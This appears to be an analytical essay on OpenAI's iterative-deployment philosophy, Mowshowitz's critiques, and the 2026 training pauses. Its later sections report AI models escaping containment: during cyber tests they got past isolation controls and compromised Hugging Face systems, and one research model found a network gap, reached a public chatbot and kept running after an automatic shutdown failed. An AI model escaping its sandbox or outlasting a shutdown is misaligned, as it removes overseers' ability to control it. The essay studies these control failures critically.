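AI has become more capable quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, measured progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they found that time horizons on their largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

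METR also examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

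These findings matter to the overhang argument because a hardware shortage slows takeoff only if hardware limits progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treated the METR assessment as strong evidence for short timelines and more moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which AI research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a hardware limit. In his view, this ruled out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back, but it did not rule out a later limit. So AGI may be arriving early, as Altman hoped, without hardware yet slowing progress as his argument requires.

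The evidence on coordination is also mixed. In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies publicly supported slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). An agreement may be easier to reach when there are only a few leading developers, but it also looks more like a cartel.

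Neither record shows what would have happened if AGI had been on course to arrive later. By the 2040s, there might have been more developers, more of them in China, and chips cheap enough for many groups to build AGI. Governments might also have had time to write an antitrust exemption and negotiate a treaty. The rapid progress of 2026 fits both Altman's view that a long delay would have made takeoff even faster and his critics' view that it would have given people years to prepare with little downside. Choosing between them would require knowing how much unused hardware and how many undiscovered methods the delay would have left.

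## OpenAI's 2025 defence of iterative deployment

In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defended iterative deployment more fully than Altman had in 2023, but left out the argument for building AGI soon. It does not mention compute overhangs or the safest combination of timelines and takeoff. OpenAI based its defence on how it expected AI to progress. It wrote that it used to think of AGI as a sudden moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but had come to expect a long series of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as one of them.

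OpenAI argued that if AI's usefulness jumps suddenly, the systems before the jump will have little in common with those after it, so developers can only practise for the later systems by treating today's models as far more dangerous than they look. If usefulness grows steadily, each model closely resembles the next, and the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the one people are already using. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

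In 2023 Altman had presented gradual release as a way to avoid a sudden jump, but warned that the final stages might go quickly anyway. In 2025 OpenAI took steady growth as its working assumption and did not repeat the warning, though it said it was open to being wrong about how progress would unfold. It also conceded that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that if a model's risks ever outweighed its benefits, it might restrict the model to trusted users or a closed environment, or release things the AI had made while keeping the AI itself private.

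### Two readings of GPT-2

OpenAI illustrated the older view with GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The Decoder reported that the company first released only a smaller version because it feared people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. Little harm followed when OpenAI released the full model later that year, and the company now cites the episode as a case of "outsized caution".

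Mowshowitz thought this was the wrong lesson. In his 2025 reply, *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he recalled that people had demanded the full model immediately, in a form anyone could download, when nobody understood what its effects might be. A developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. By holding the full version back for a while, OpenAI could "test that theory while still being able to turn the damn thing off". The worry turned out to be groundless, but that does not necessarily mean the precaution was a mistake.

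Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made much the same complaint, saying that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the new document subtly tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This matters more than who is right about 2019, because if OpenAI remembers its caution over GPT-2 as an embarrassment, the next employee who wants to hold a model back for a vague but serious reason will have to argue against the company's own history.

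The only reasons available early enough to act on may be vague ones. Mowshowitz argued that people who wait for visible effects before responding to exponential growth will always respond too late. If a harm doubles every six months and a response takes a year to organise, the harm will be four times as large when the response arrives as it was when people decided to act.

### Agreement on a condition

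Mowshowitz nevertheless agreed with OpenAI's policy "at the current margins", given proper precautions. He called the document mostly very good and thought making models available was helpful on net. But he suspected OpenAI released models mainly for business reasons, and that the safety case happened to support the same choice for now. He thought iterative deployment could be great "if and only if" a developer used it partly "to figure out when to stop".

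Mowshowitz wanted the evidence from each release to be able to show that the next system should not be released, or should not be built yet. A company could do all the learning OpenAI describes without meeting this condition. It could keep releasing models, studying their failures and fixing them indefinitely, and get better at the fixes each time. OpenAI has accepted in principle that evidence could be used as Mowshowitz wanted. *Hello World*, the opening post of its alignment blog, says that studying safety could inform decisions such as "whether the whole field should slow development". The 2025 document is less clear about what would lead OpenAI itself to stop. For deployment criteria, it refers to the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities. Otherwise, OpenAI promises to work hard on reducing unacceptable risks so that people can still have the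 benefits.

A company can experiment more safely if it can undo a release. Mowshowitz distinguished open from closed iterative deployment, and said that closed deployment can be far more aggressive and still be responsible. He did not define the terms, but his discussion of GPT-2 suggests that "open" means publishing a model for download and "closed" means keeping it on the developer's own computers. A developer that finds a serious fault in a closed model can restrict it or switch it off for everyone. This does not help with a system that can escape the developer's control.

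### Jumps in a steady series

Mowshowitz objected that some steps in a fairly smooth series matter much more than others, because old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He listed GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible examples of such steps from OpenAI's own history. He did not expect AI to go instantly from being of little use to improving itself.

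The list is weaker evidence than it looks. All five systems let people do new things, but Mowshowitz did not show that any of them made existing safety methods fail, and OpenAI could cite them as jumps that iterative deployment had handled. He expected the most important changes to come later. He thought alignment methods would probably stop working at about the same time as failures became more dangerous, because greater capability would cause both.

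Mowshowitz made a better argument in a brief remark about removing people from a process. If an AI does nine of a job's ten steps in a few seconds and a person takes an hour over the tenth, making the AI better at its nine steps saves almost no time. Once the AI can also do the tenth, the whole job takes seconds, which is hundreds of times faster. OpenAI's claim was about increasing usefulness, which jumps in this example even though the AI has only gone from doing nine steps to doing ten.

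To guard against unexpected failures, OpenAI stacked several defences so that all of them would have to fail before anything serious happened. Mowshowitz approved, but expected the layers to fail together against a capable model whose alignment training had gone wrong, because the skills that defeat one layer mostly defeat the others. Layers that fail together protect little better than a single layer, and the same is true of repeated releases that share a blind spot. He suggested counting the four layers beyond training as at most one extra chance to prevent a serious failure.

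Mowshowitz thought OpenAI assumed that AI would remain a "mere tool". He expected competition to push people to give AI more and more authority, because doing so would work better locally. People could gradually lose control even if every model did what its user asked and every release looked like a success. A company watching for misbehaviour would not learn from such releases when to stop.

### What ChatGPT set off

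OpenAI compared the launch of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because people who expected sudden progress saw it as harmful to safety, while people who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn. Mowshowitz replied that the launch's main effects were to act as a "starting gun" for AI use and spending, bring OpenAI money and attention, and help turn it into a product company. He said these effects had little to do with that disagreement. Rivals can also train their own models on a released model's answers, and a habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready can spread through an industry.

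This is his 2023 objection about racing, in a form that holds even if OpenAI is right about continuity. He did leave open whether the effects of ChatGPT were good on balance. There is also a limit to how often a starting gun matters. Once several companies are spending billions on AI, one more model probably adds less to the race than ChatGPT did, which may help explain why Mowshowitz could accept new releases in 2025. (He did not give this reason himself.)

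Mowshowitz's position had changed less than his agreement suggests. He had not been afraid of ChatGPT or GPT-4 in 2023 either, and he still expected today's safety methods to fail when they mattered most and still distrusted a policy that suited OpenAI's business so well. But his case no longer depended on a takeoff lasting days, and he now wrote that current trends in AI behaviour might reverse gradually or suddenly. OpenAI had also changed its position by adopting the goal of alignment methods that "improve rather than break" as models become more intelligent, and Mowshowitz agreed with that goal. One such method has a model reason about its written rules before it answers. He thought it would work well in the short term but predicted disaster if a much more capable system applied it in unfamiliar situations.

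### The stopping condition in 2026

OpenAI stopped work on its models several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that a limited number of staff had been using. The staff saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company suspended access and wrote new tests based on those failures. Iterative deployment worked here as OpenAI had said it would, but the users were employees rather than the public.

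OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a more serious incident from the same month. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls isolating them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company did so partly because it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. That part of the decision rested on a measurement against a threshold OpenAI had set beforehand, which is close to what Mowshowitz had asked for.

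On September 20, a research model in training that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". In response, OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future.

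Training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). By then OpenAI had written in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, set out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. Frontier training now takes place offline and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a stop order must end a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

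This counts in OpenAI's favour. In 2023 Mowshowitz doubted that a company built around releases could stop, but OpenAI halted its most valuable research over an incident that seems to have done little damage. It also abandoned the affected run and planned to start again with further alignment work. What OpenAI learned in July may have helped in September, because it had expanded its monitoring in between, and the system raised an alert within 15 minutes.

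A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In August OpenAI had told staff to pause activity after the most serious alerts if they could not rule out a real problem within half an hour. The network restrictions and the shutdown both failed, while monitoring and a human operator eventually worked. TechSpot's account does not suggest that the model disabled the shutdown. The defences did not all fail together as Mowshowitz feared, though this model does not seem to have been trying to defeat them all.

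The incident fits his argument better in another respect, because the model had no public users who could have revealed the problem, and the lessons of release would have come too late for a more dangerous system that got out during training. OpenAI could reply that it had learned about agents in general from earlier public models, and that it had also favoured testing in secure environments in its 2025 document. But those tests are a reason to study models closely, whether or not a company releases them. The new paperwork also brings OpenAI nearer to Mowshowitz's 2023 view that checks matter most before training, though he wanted outsiders to do the checking and to have the power to stop a training run.

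It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would stop if doing so hurt its customers. The September pause affected only internal development, and ChatGPT and the public API kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. A stronger test came on September 28, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when the company delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to balance its increased persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

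These stops were all temporary, with a fault to fix or a standard to reach. Mowshowitz's condition also covers cases where the evidence gives developers no good reason to think their methods will work on the next system, however many faults they fix. OpenAI has begun to address such cases. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to show, at each of a series of capability thresholds, that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet proposed where that threshold should be or what developers would have to do to pass it.
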